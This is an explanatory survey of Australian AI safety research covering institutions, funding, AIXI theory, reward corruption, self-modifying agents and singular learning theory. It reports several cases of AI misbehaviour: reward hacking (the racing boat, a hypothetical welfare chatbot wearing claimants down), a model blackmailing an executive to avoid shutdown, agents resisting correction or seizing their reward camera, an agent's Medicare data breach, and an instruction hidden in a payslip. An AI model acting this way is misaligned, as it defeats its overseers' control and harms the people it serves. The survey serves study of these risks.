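# AI safety, alignment and normative AI research in Australian universities

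## What counts as AI safety research, and who does it in Australia

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Researchers try to build systems that pursue the goals their makers set, test models for dangerous behaviour, and look for ways to keep them reliable under error, attack and misuse. Australia's researchers in the field are mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and specialists in accident prevention. Most work at universities, and others work at CSIRO, the national science agency, chiefly in its data and digital research unit, Data61. Since 2026 the federal government has also had its own testing unit, the Australian AI Safety Institute.

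AI safety research covers a wide range of work. Marcus Hutter and Weatherall, for example, both address harm from AI but share almost no methods. Hutter gave the keynote at the 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum, on making superintelligent machines safe using AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent. In *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he describes his field as a top-down mathematical approach to AI, with roots in the theory of computation and probability. Weatherall (2026), a professor of law at the University of Sydney, wrote *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* after the July 2026 forum. It begins with apps that fake nude pictures, with scams and voice cloning, and with chatbots that had isolated teenagers.

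### One chatbot, several questions

A single welfare system can illustrate the federal government's distinction between familiar AI harms and new ones. In *AI Safety Forum*, his speech to the 2026 forum as assistant minister for the digital economy, Andrew Charlton placed the fairness of automated decisions about a person's income among the familiar harms on the near horizon. He placed systems whose goals drift from those of their designers on the frontier of new harms, and one of his examples was a system that "screens our welfare claims".

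Suppose a government department uses a chatbot to make the first assessment of every welfare claim. The chatbot is built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can serve many uses. It interviews the claimant, reads payslips and medical certificates, and recommends that an official pay or refuse the claim. The department has tuned it by reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn more of a numerical score called the reward. In this case, the reward rises whenever a claim closes quickly and no appeal follows.

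Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Researchers in this field would start from the gap between what the department wants (to pay those who qualify and refuse those who do not) and what the score rewards. Charlton illustrated such a gap with a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which an AI earned points in a boat racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting targets for points without ever finishing the race. The chatbot might similarly raise its score by discouraging claimants. If it kept asking for more documents, some people would give up, and their claims would close without appeal.

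Ordinary testing might not expose the fault. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so give different answers on new cases. One version of the chatbot might have learned the eligibility rules, while another might have learned to approve whatever resembles past approvals. They would give the same advice on last year's claims, but their advice would differ if the law changed or a flood brought in people who had never claimed before.

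Deciding whose intentions count is harder than the definition suggests. Charlton explains alignment as making sure that AI systems "do what we intend", while Weatherall explains it as trying to keep them in line with their users' values and goals. In this case the user is the claimant, who wants the money. The department wants correct decisions at low cost, and the company that built the underlying model has its own rules on how customers may use it. The chatbot cannot always satisfy all of them, and which should prevail is not an engineering question.

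Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or societal collapse. A bad welfare chatbot would hurt many people, but not on that scale. Researchers on catastrophic risk would care more about the chatbot's underlying model, such as whether it could help someone make a pathogen, or whether officials could still correct it once copies of it also ran the tax office and the power grid. Misalignment and deliberate misuse can both lead to catastrophe, so the terms "catastrophic risk" and "misalignment" overlap but do not mean the same thing.

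The evidence for concerns about frontier AI is still mostly experimental. Charlton cited a stress test in which a model facing shutdown blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of trials, and acknowledged that it was a deliberately engineered simulation. He told the forum that the time to act was while such behaviour remained in the laboratory. By then, an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited supervision, had already caused a breach in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct implications minor, which seems fair, but the delay is hard to dismiss.

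Plenty of AI safety work concerns plainer failures than these. The chatbot might handle a claim in Vietnamese less well than one in English, a fraudster might get a claim through by hiding an instruction in a scanned payslip, or one claimant might coax out another's medical records. Software engineers then have to build what this research finds into a working service. This job is called responsible AI engineering, and it turns ethical and safety principles into software design, testing and management practices. For the chatbot, it might mean logging every recommendation, requiring a person to review each refusal, and giving a named official the power to switch the chatbot off.

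AI ethics is research on fairness, privacy, accountability and the social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. An ethics researcher might check whether the chatbot refuses casual workers more often than salaried ones with the same entitlement, or follow refused claimants to see if any of them can find out who is responsible. Normative AI research covers the moral and political standards that should govern AI systems and the people who run them. Researchers in this field would ask whether the state may let a machine make such decisions at all, and what reasons it owes to people it refuses. The two fields depend on each other, because researchers need both a measurement of the gap between casual and salaried workers and an account of when unequal treatment is wrong to judge whether the chatbot treats casual workers wrongly.

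Sociotechnical AI safety, which spans these fields, is the view that safety depends on the people and institutions around a model as well as on the model itself. For example, an official who must approve a model's decision to refuse an application is a safeguard only if she has the time, training and authority to disagree with it.

### Four classes of work

The fields blur into each other in practice, and the names that organisations use for their own work do not help much. Australia’s AI Safety Institute defines "AI safety science" as the study of how to measure, understand and shape the behaviour of AI systems and their impacts in the wider world. Nearly everything described so far fits under that. Johns Hopkins University describes the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, the research group of the philosopher Seth Lazar, as working on "AI safety, governance, and resilience",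 with projects that run from testing the moral reasoning of language models to rethinking basic political theory. Four classes give a finer sieve:

- Alignment and catastrophic risk: does a system pursue the goals that people intend, can people keep control of it, and could it contribute to harm on a catastrophic scale?
- Technical safety of present systems: does a system that exists now work reliably, withstand attack and keep its data to itself, and how can engineers test for that?
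- Normative theory: which moral and political standards should apply to AI systems, and to those who own and use them?
- Ethics and social effects: what do AI systems do to people, workplaces and public institutions, who bears the cost, and who answers for it?

The class of a piece of work depends on the question it tries to answer, not on the author's department, the method or the funder. A philosopher who argues about whether an AI system would resist being switched off is working on alignment, while a mathematician who tests a hospital's software for errors is not. A piece of work may fall into two classes. For example, a test of how well a language model reasons about moral cases measures a present system, but it also requires a theory of good moral reasoning.

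Applying the rule takes judgement. Authors often present a narrow result as part of a large problem, and a paper on a toy robot may open with risks to civilisation. It is safer to classify a paper by the question its results would answer if they held up than by the question in its opening paragraph. The line between alignment and the technical safety of present systems is also not simply one between future and present. The racing boat was a real program ten years ago, and its failure was a failure of alignment. A later comparison, after the cases have been described, covers how the Australian work divides among the classes.

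### Who pays

The Australian Research Council (ARC), the main public funder of non-medical university research, supports people, projects and centres. Susan Wei, a statistician at Monash University, held one of its early-career fellowships. Lazar held an ARC Future Fellowship, a mid-career award, from 2022 to 2025, according to a curriculum vitae on the MINT Lab site. The ARC's Linkage scheme funds projects that universities run with outside partners. One Linkage grant gave Lazar's lab and its partners A$495,000 to study socially responsible insurance in the age of AI. Insurance Australia Group, a large insurer, added A$350,000 and the Australian National University (ANU) A$100,000, bringing the total to A$945,000, according to the MINT Lab. The ARC's largest awards go to Centres of Excellence, which bring several universities together for a period of years. One of these centres studies automated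 decision-making.

CSIRO's researchers work for a government agency and do not depend on university grants in the same way as academics do. The Department of Defence pays for work on military robots and autonomous vehicles, through its own scientists and through research centres it shares with universities and companies.

Companies sometimes fund a project, as the insurer did. They also give researchers posts. Google took Lazar on for six months at one day a week, Wei was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in Sydney, and Hutter moved outright to DeepMind in London in 2019.

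Philanthropists fill some of the gaps, often from overseas. ADM+S's *Prof Seth Lazar* lists the Templeton World Charity Foundation and AI2050, a philanthropic programme for AI research, alongside the ARC and the insurer as funders of his work. Such grants can be small; his lab received one of US$50,000 for workshops. Philanthropists also support people outside universities. The Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll* describes a researcher who took a master's degree in mathematics at Melbourne, worked independently on money from Lightspeed Grants, and now holds a post at the institute, an independent research body in Sydney. Timaeus, a nonprofit that does alignment research, pays part of the cost.

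### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The institute is a unit of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which set it up in 2026 under the National AI Plan. It aims to analyse and test new AI models and applications, support regulators and agencies as they respond to emerging risks and harms, and shape safe AI development, deployment and international governance in Australia's interests. It has its own technical staff, though Weatherall doubts its budget is large enough. It works with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

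The institute does not regulate anyone. On 10 November 2026, after the Medicare breach, the government announced safety obligations for the companies that build the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a separate new regulator would enforce them, with technical expertise from the institute. Information Age adds that the institute would carry out the independent assessments of models. None of this was law at the end of 2026, and the government had not yet published a draft bill.

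### Nine cases

Nine bodies of research, eight in universities and one at Data61, show the range of Australian work. They are ordered roughly by subject, from the mathematics of agents to the social effects of automated decisions, and are not ranked.

Several of the people who built up AI safety research at Australian universities have moved on, which makes its present status hard to record. Daniel Murfet, who applied singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to alignment, left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. He moved again in June 2026, the month *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch of Sequent, a new alignment nonprofit. Hoogland, one of its founders, lists Murfet in the founding team and explains that the organisation has since become Resolution. Its main office is in Berkeley, California,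 though some staff work from Melbourne.

Lazar's position is less clear. He has been a professor at Johns Hopkins University in the United States since 2025. Johns Hopkins describes his ANU chair as an earlier post, but the MINT Lab site still listed him at both universities in March 2026.

| Body of research | Institution | Main question | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of general agents | ANU | What would an ideal agent do in an unknown environment, and could people make it safe? | Hutter works at DeepMind in London and is an honorary professor at ANU |
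| Singular learning theory | Melbourne, Monash, Sydney | How do training data shape a network's inner structure and its behaviour on new cases? | Murfet is at Resolution; Wei is at Monash |
| Agents with several objectives, and explanation | Federation, Deakin, Melbourne | How can an agent balance competing goals and explain its choices to people? | Spread over separate university groups |
| Shutdown-seeking AI and takeover arguments | Australian Catholic University | Would an AI that wanted to be switched off be safer, and how strong is the case that AI could seize power? | Simon Goldstein, its leading author, has moved to the University of Hong Kong |
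| AI risk catalogues and system-safety studies | Queensland universities | What harms could AI cause, and how do they arise from whole systems of people and machines? | Paul Salmon was due to join the AI Safety Institute as a research lead in July |
| Responsible AI engineering and agent safety | CSIRO's Data61 | How can developers turn principles into designs, tests and controls? | Active; CSIRO leads an alignment project with the institute and British partners |
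| Moral and political philosophy of AI | ANU | What would make the power of AI systems, and of their owners, legitimate? | Lazar is at Johns Hopkins; accounts of his ANU post differ |
| Ethics of military autonomous systems | Several universities | May armed forces delegate decisions about force to machines, and who is then responsible? | No single home |
| Automated decision-making and society | ARC Centre of Excellence, with its base at RMIT University | What do automated decisions do to people, and how can institutions make them fair and accountable? | Active |

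The groups are less separate than they look in the table. Murfet and Wei helped organise *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a six-week programme at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute at the end of 2025, and Hutter lectured there. Its second-last day ended with a question session on AI policy and a talk on the mathematics of evaluations. Some work also takes place outside the nine groups. The Gradient Institute and the AI Safety Institute are developing a framework for the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, which can cause harm even if no single organisation has done anything wrong.

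## Theory of general agents at the Australian National University

Marcus Hutter's research starts from the question of how an agent should ideally act if it has unlimited computing power but no initial knowledge of its surroundings. In 2000, while working at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland, he proposed a mathematical agent named AIXI as the answer. He later took the theory to ANU, where his students and collaborators used it to work out how a very capable agent could go wrong. Their work is alignment research in the strict sense and consists mostly of definitions and proofs.

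### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle $t$ it takes an action $a_t$, and its environment returns a percept $e_t$, which contains an observation and a reward $r_t$. An environment is any rule that gives the probability of the next percept from everything that has happened so far, so a chess game and a welfare office both qualify. The agent does not know which environment it faces, and it decides as follows:

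1. Every environment that a computer program could simulate is a candidate.
2. Each candidate $\nu$ starts with the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Here $K(\nu)$ is the candidate's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Simple worlds therefore start with more weight than complicated ones.
3. As percepts arrive, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to what happened.
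4. The agent considers every plan up to a last cycle $m$, works out the reward that each plan would bring on average across the weighted candidates, and takes the first action of the best one. After the next percept it repeats the calculation.

Suppose one candidate needs a program of 20 bits and another needs 30. The shorter one starts with $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer. If the longer one predicts every percept with certainty while the shorter gives each percept only even odds, the two draw level after ten percepts. In symbols, the whole rule is

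$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_m\mid a_1\ldots a_m)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all environments and gives the weighted probability of one complete history of percepts. The bracket before it holds the rewards still to come in that history. The rest works back from the last cycle to the present, maximising over the agent's actions and averaging over percepts, which it does not control. The sum over environments must be innermost. If it were outside the maximisations, the agent would plan separately for each environment, as if its next move would reveal which one it was in, and would gain nothing from exploring. With the sum innermost, AIXI explores without a separate instruction, because an action that reduces its uncertainty raises the reward it can expect later.

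AIXI earns the highest average reward over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more, though it does not earn the highest reward in every world. Hutter and Shane Legg, his former doctoral student and a co-founder of DeepMind, defined intelligence as this average, so AIXI gets the top score by definition.

No computer can run AIXI, because finding $K(\nu)$ would require checking every shorter program, and some of those programs never stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter also described AIXItl, a computable variant that limits the length and running time of its candidate programs. It is still impractically slow, since its computation time grows exponentially with the permitted program length.

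The choice of weights is another weak point, because the weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. In 2015, Hutter and his student Jan Leike proved that a badly chosen language can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews that result and a remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one candidate at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true.

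### When the reward signal is wrong

AIXI maximises the reward it receives, so a faulty reward signal leads to faulty behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem in a simpler setting with a finite number of states. Tom Everitt was then a doctoral student at ANU. Three of his co-authors worked at DeepMind, and an ARC grant paid for part of the research.

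In their model, every state $s$ has a true reward between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers care about. A corruption function converts this true reward into the observed reward, the only one the agent sees. In most states the two rewards are equal. In their example of a corrupt state, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward while the house stays dirty. The racing boat that circled its lagoon also fits the model.

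They measured an agent by its regret, which is the true reward an agent with full knowledge of the world would have collected minus the true reward this agent collected. They took the worst case over all the worlds the agent might be in. Regret averaged over time ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1.

Without further assumptions, no agent does well in the worst case. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function compensates, so that the agent observes exactly the same thing in both. The agent loses in one world whatever it gains in the other, so no strategy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst strategy. For example, the robot cannot tell whether the reward for the shower or the reward for baking cakes is the fake one.

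Everitt and his co-authors then made the problem easier by assuming that at most $q$ of the states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, in the sense that for any level $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$. If two or more states are corrupt, an ordinary reward maximiser can still have a time-averaged regret of $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. A more careful agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly. It has no data on which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever looks best, and that state is worthless in some world with identical observations.

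Choosing at random among the good-looking states works better. The quantilising agent, an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, explores every state, sets a threshold $\delta$, picks at random one of the states whose observed reward reaches it, and stays there. With the threshold at $1-\sqrt{q/n}$, its time-averaged regret is at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

With 100 states, one of them corrupt, the threshold is 1 − √(1/100) = 0.9. By the assumption about good states, at least ten states reach it. In the worst case exactly ten do, including the corrupt state, which is worth nothing, and the other nine are worth 0.9 each. The agent then lands on a sound state nine times in ten and earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average, against a possible 1, so its regret is at most 0.19. The negative result for the ordinary maximiser holds only when there are at least two corrupt states. With two,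 the agent's regret bound rises to about 0.26, while the maximiser's regret can reach 0.99.

The group also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while good tiles gave a reward of 0.9. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, with only one good tile, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, observed an average reward of 0.92 but received a true reward of less than 0.01. The quantilising agent received 0.38 with a threshold of 0.2, but only 0.05 with a threshold of 0.8. With four good tiles, it received between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Its results varied widely between runs, as one would expect of an agent that picks a tile at random.

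The bound relies on generous assumptions, including that an agent can stay in whatever state it likes. Everitt and colleagues admit that this is usually impossible outside toy problems. Their general version has a weaker guarantee, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. The underlying idea applies more widely than the theorem. The racing boat's circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning the race did, so an agent willing to give up a fifth of its score could have chosen at random from many winning routes.

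The other way to address reward corruption is to give the agent better information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so the only evidence about a corrupt state comes from that state. If the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen about the reward for standing in the shower, it can compare the reports. Everitt and his co-authors proved that the agent will learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, the accurate reports outnumber the corrupt ones. If one state is corrupt, observing each state from three states is enough. The result supports giving an agent several kinds of evidence about what people want, such as stories and careful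 human evaluations.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A capable agent might also change its own goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagined an agent that can, with every action, replace its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) or its utility function (the measure by which it rates what happens). The paper grew out of a workshop in a series linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment.

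Its running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a command that sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board. Whether it does so depends on how it judges the future.

If a game-playing agent can type a command that changes its utility function to give every position maximum utility, its response depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it types the command. Afterwards it gains only from preventing anyone from undoing the change. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but forecasts as if its policy could never change. It is indifferent to the command, and might type it or damage its own circuits by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function,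 but it predicts how it would play after the change. It doesn't type the command because it would then lose games.

The main theorem is that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will make only harmless changes to itself. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The ANU theorem covers all optimal policies, as safety requires.

But the theorem holds whether the agent's goal is good or bad. If the designers chose the wrong utility function and try to replace it, a realistic agent will resist. If the welfare chatbot had been such an agent, it would have defended a score that rewarded it for wearing claimants down. A realistic agent might also turn itself into one that no longer learns or explores, since both can reduce utility in the short run. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the program that reports the chess results,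 which would leave the utility function intact but feed it false information.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) classified such results by problem in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They compared the research agendas of several laboratories and institutes, including ANU, and found the same problems recurring. Corrupted reward belongs to value specification, or getting an agent to work towards the right goals. Self-modification belongs to reliability, or keeping the agent to those goals. Corrigibility, a separate problem, is whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake, and the realistic agent will not. They justified studying machines that did not yet exist by comparing this to a city building for earthquakes even when the chance of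 one is fairly low.

### Cohen's agents

Michael Cohen, who worked with Hutter and then moved to Oxford, looked for agent designs that would have no use for power. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed putting the agent's computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back observations and a reward. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent maximises reward only within the current episode. By the time its words can affect the outside world, the agent has already received all its reward for the episode, so it gains nothing from influence outside the room.

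The agent learns with the help of a human mentor. At the start of each episode, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor choose the actions, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to do so. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They speculate that it would do far better than the mentor. The safety argument also depends on the agent's model of the world being right about when the reward becomes final, so they designed its starting weights to make a wrong belief about this unlikely in the long run. They published a follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

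The agent in this design still has a reason to charm or mislead the operator, the only person in the room, because the operator types in its reward. The proofs also require the agent to model the entire world, and its inventors call the agent "not remotely tractable".

In 2020 Cohen and Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent that does not need to be confined to a sealed room. It keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. A single parameter sets how many models it considers. Given an assumption about the models, they proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented kind of event, even if nobody has listed the events to avoid. Such an agent would learn very little by itself, so it also defers to a mentor, less and less often as it learns.

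Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne of Oxford then argued in 2022 that an ordinary advanced agent would interfere with its own reward. In their thought experiment, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's data fit equally well with the reward being the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. The agent can easily test this by holding a card with a 1 on it up to the lens, and it will find that the reward follows what the camera sees. It then gets the most reward by securing the camera against anyone who might take the card away, which might include people.

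That conclusion depends on several assumptions about the agent. It must form hypotheses at least as well as people do, plan rationally under uncertainty, and have no strong built-in preference for the reading its designers intended. The agent must also lose little by running the test, and be able to prevail over people who try to stop it. In the same year, the alignment researcher Alex Turner challenged the picture behind such arguments. He argued that reward shapes a network during training, but nothing guarantees that the finished network will represent reward, let alone plan to obtain it. The assumption about built-in preferences also looks weaker for a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, where the intended reading is the common one.

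Cohen and his co-authors' argument was conditional, though, and Turner's objection mostly limits which systems it covers. The argument is hard to fault for an agent that does plan over long periods to maximise a signal it has learned to predict. Cohen drew the policy conclusion in 2024, when he and four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in *Science* that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable agents of that kind.

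### How far the theory reaches

The most common objection to the programme is that nobody can build AIXI or anything close to it. Cohen and colleagues reply that "future AI" is too vague to prove anything about, whereas a definite algorithm, even one that cannot be built, at least lets people check an argument. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines without explaining how to build one. The report concedes that modern AI owes little to the theory.

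How closely AIXI resembles language models is harder to judge. Genewein and colleagues cite work, including a 2023 paper led by Hutter's student Elliot Catt, showing that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. Training a large model to predict text would then be a rough, computationally feasible version of AIXI's weighing of hypotheses, with planning software added on top. The argument is suggestive, but the people making it have a stake in the theory, and they call the case neither complete nor conclusive. Current models learn poorly after training and plan unreliably, while AIXI does both perfectly by definition. The safety results apply to language models even less directly. A language model has no utility function that an engineer could look up, so it is unclear which of the three chess players it resembles.

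AIXI also cannot model any environment that contains it, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment, alongside others like themselves. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI from rewards to other utility functions over whole histories, provided that they are continuous, meaning roughly that events in the very distant future make little difference. Such an agent would have no reward channel to corrupt, but someone would still have to specify the right utility function. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) reformulates the agent in terms of quantum information.

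In a 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues recorded two further doubts. Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, had argued that AIXI's weighting of simple programs is dangerous, because some of those programs would simulate agents that would want to influence whoever relied on the predictions. The reviewers were unsure whether this would affect any practical system. Eric Drexler had questioned whether advanced AI needs to be an agent at all, since a collection of specialised tools might do the same work without long-term goals. In response, the reviewers cited Nick Bostrom and others, who worried that the incentive to give such tools more general abilities would be too strong to resist.

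Hutter wrote in the abstract for his November 2025 lectures at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute that his theory "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions". His own students' results count against this claim. Even with faster computers, the robot could not determine whether to trust the shower, and an agent could not determine whether its designers had chosen the right goal.

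### Where the group went

Most of the people who did this work left Australia, many of them for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Leike finished his doctorate at ANU, worked at DeepMind, and joined OpenAI, where he co-led the team that studied how to control superintelligent AI. He left for Anthropic in May 2024. Everitt went to DeepMind, as did Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's doctoral students. Daniel Filan, who worked on the self-modification paper, did his doctorate at Berkeley, and Cohen moved there after Oxford.

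Catt completed his ANU thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), under Hutter and Joel Veness, and also joined DeepMind. David Quarel wrote the 2024 textbook on the theory with Hutter and Catt. He has since worked with a team at Timaeus on the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

Hutter remains at DeepMind and is still an honorary professor at ANU, and *From AGI to ASI* lists both affiliations. He also took part in the university's Humanising Machine Intelligence project. The last notice on his website about doctoral scholarships and a postdoctoral position in the group dates from 2018 and is marked "postponed".

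## Singular learning theory at Melbourne, Monash and Sydney

Neural networks often learn simple solutions before complicated ones, even though engineers do not build in a preference for simplicity, as Hutter did with AIXI. Singular learning theory offers a mathematical explanation. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed it over some twenty years as a theory of Bayesian statistics, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible model and revises those probabilities as data arrive. Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei, then colleagues at the University of Melbourne, applied it to neural networks, and from about 2023 Murfet began using it for alignment research. He wants to know which of the many solutions to a task a network will learn, and when it will switch from one to another.

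### Why ordinary statistics fails

A neural network computes its answers from a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of error on the data. The standard theorems of statistics assume that different parameter settings always give different models, and that even a tiny change in the parameters changes the predictions. Under those assumptions, a Bayesian learner's beliefs settle into a bell curve around the best setting, and the curve narrows as more data come in.

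Neural networks break both assumptions. Many use units that pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If an engineer doubles every weight leading into such a unit and halves every weight leading out, the network still computes the same function. A setting of the weights with free directions like this is called degenerate. Statisticians could ignore these directions if every setting had the same ones, but some solutions have more freedom than others, as Murfet explained in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 interview by Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. A Bayesian learner favours solutions with more freedom.

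Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures this freedom. In the simplest cases, it is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. In Murfet's example, which has ten parameters, λ is 5 if the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squares, one for each parameter. If only eight squares appear, two parameters can vary without changing the loss, and λ is 4. A lower λ therefore means a more degenerate solution, and researchers in the field also treat λ as a measure of complexity.

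In general, λ is defined by the volume of the settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. If there are two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and the loss is $(u+v)^2$, a rise in $u$ can cancel a fall in $v$, so λ is ½ rather than 1. Dividing ε by 100 then cuts the volume to a tenth, whereas with λ = 1 it would cut the volume to a hundredth. A direction in which the loss rises like a fourth power adds only ¼ to λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

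### Accuracy against complexity

After seeing $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner assigns each region of parameter space a probability, called its posterior probability. Watanabe worked with the region's free energy $F$, which falls as that probability rises. For large $n$ he proved that, approximately,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example at the best point in the region and the logarithm is the natural one. The accuracy term grows in proportion to the data, and the complexity term grows far more slowly. With few examples a simple solution can therefore beat a more accurate one.

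Suppose solution A has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, while solution B is more accurate (L = 0.09) but more complex (λ = 10).

| Examples seen ($n$) | $F$ of solution A | $F$ of solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | A |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 | About even |
| 20,000 | 2,019.8 | 1,899.0 | B |

The two are equally probable when $n/\log n$ equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in $L$. Here that ratio is 8 ÷ 0.01 = 800, so $n$ is about 7,100. The switch from A to B is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 6,000 examples A is about 15,000 times as probable as B, and at 8,000 B is about 3,300 times as probable as A. Researchers call this switch a phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of water.

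The formula leaves out smaller terms, including one that depends on the learner's starting beliefs. Murfet told AXRP that this term was large enough to matter in his group's experiments on a toy network. The learning coefficient also affects performance on new data, where Watanabe's theory puts the expected error about λ/n above its lowest possible value. With 10,000 examples, this excess would be about 0.001 for the more complex solution B and 0.0002 for solution A.

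### Estimating the coefficient

Before Murfet's group began, finding λ exactly could take a doctoral student and some hard algebraic geometry for a single model. Murfet doubted that anyone would ever do it for networks with a hundred million parameters. Wei and Edmund Lau, his doctoral student, tried a cheap approximation, a random walk through parameter space known as stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics:

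1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Take many small steps. Each step moves downhill on the loss, adds random noise, and includes a pull back towards $w^*$.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply the difference by $n\beta$, where β sets how strongly the loss constrains the walk.

The walk gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient, the λ of one particular solution. If the solution is very degenerate, the walk can move far without raising the loss, and the estimate is low.

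Lau and Zach Furman tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no non-linear units and whose true coefficients the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out. The estimates were fairly accurate for networks with up to a hundred million parameters, which surprised Murfet. He warned that linear networks are less degenerate than real ones, and that nobody knew whether the absolute values were right for language models. He put more trust in changes in the estimate during training.

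### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and estimated λ throughout training. One, with about three million parameters, learned to predict the next word of ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned a form of regression in which its prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule and it had to predict the output for a further input. Murfet had the idea for the method and coordinated the project, and Wei, by then at Monash, advised on the estimates.

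The researchers marked a boundary wherever the λ curve levelled off, which gave five stages for each network. They then measured the network's behaviour and internal structure to check for changes in each stage.

| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Predicts the next word from the current word alone |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | Uses word position and learns common phrases |
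| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Builds components that look back one word; λ falls |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Completes an "induction circuit", which finds an earlier copy of the current word and predicts what followed it |
| Regression model | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts zero |
| Regression model | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples in its prompt |
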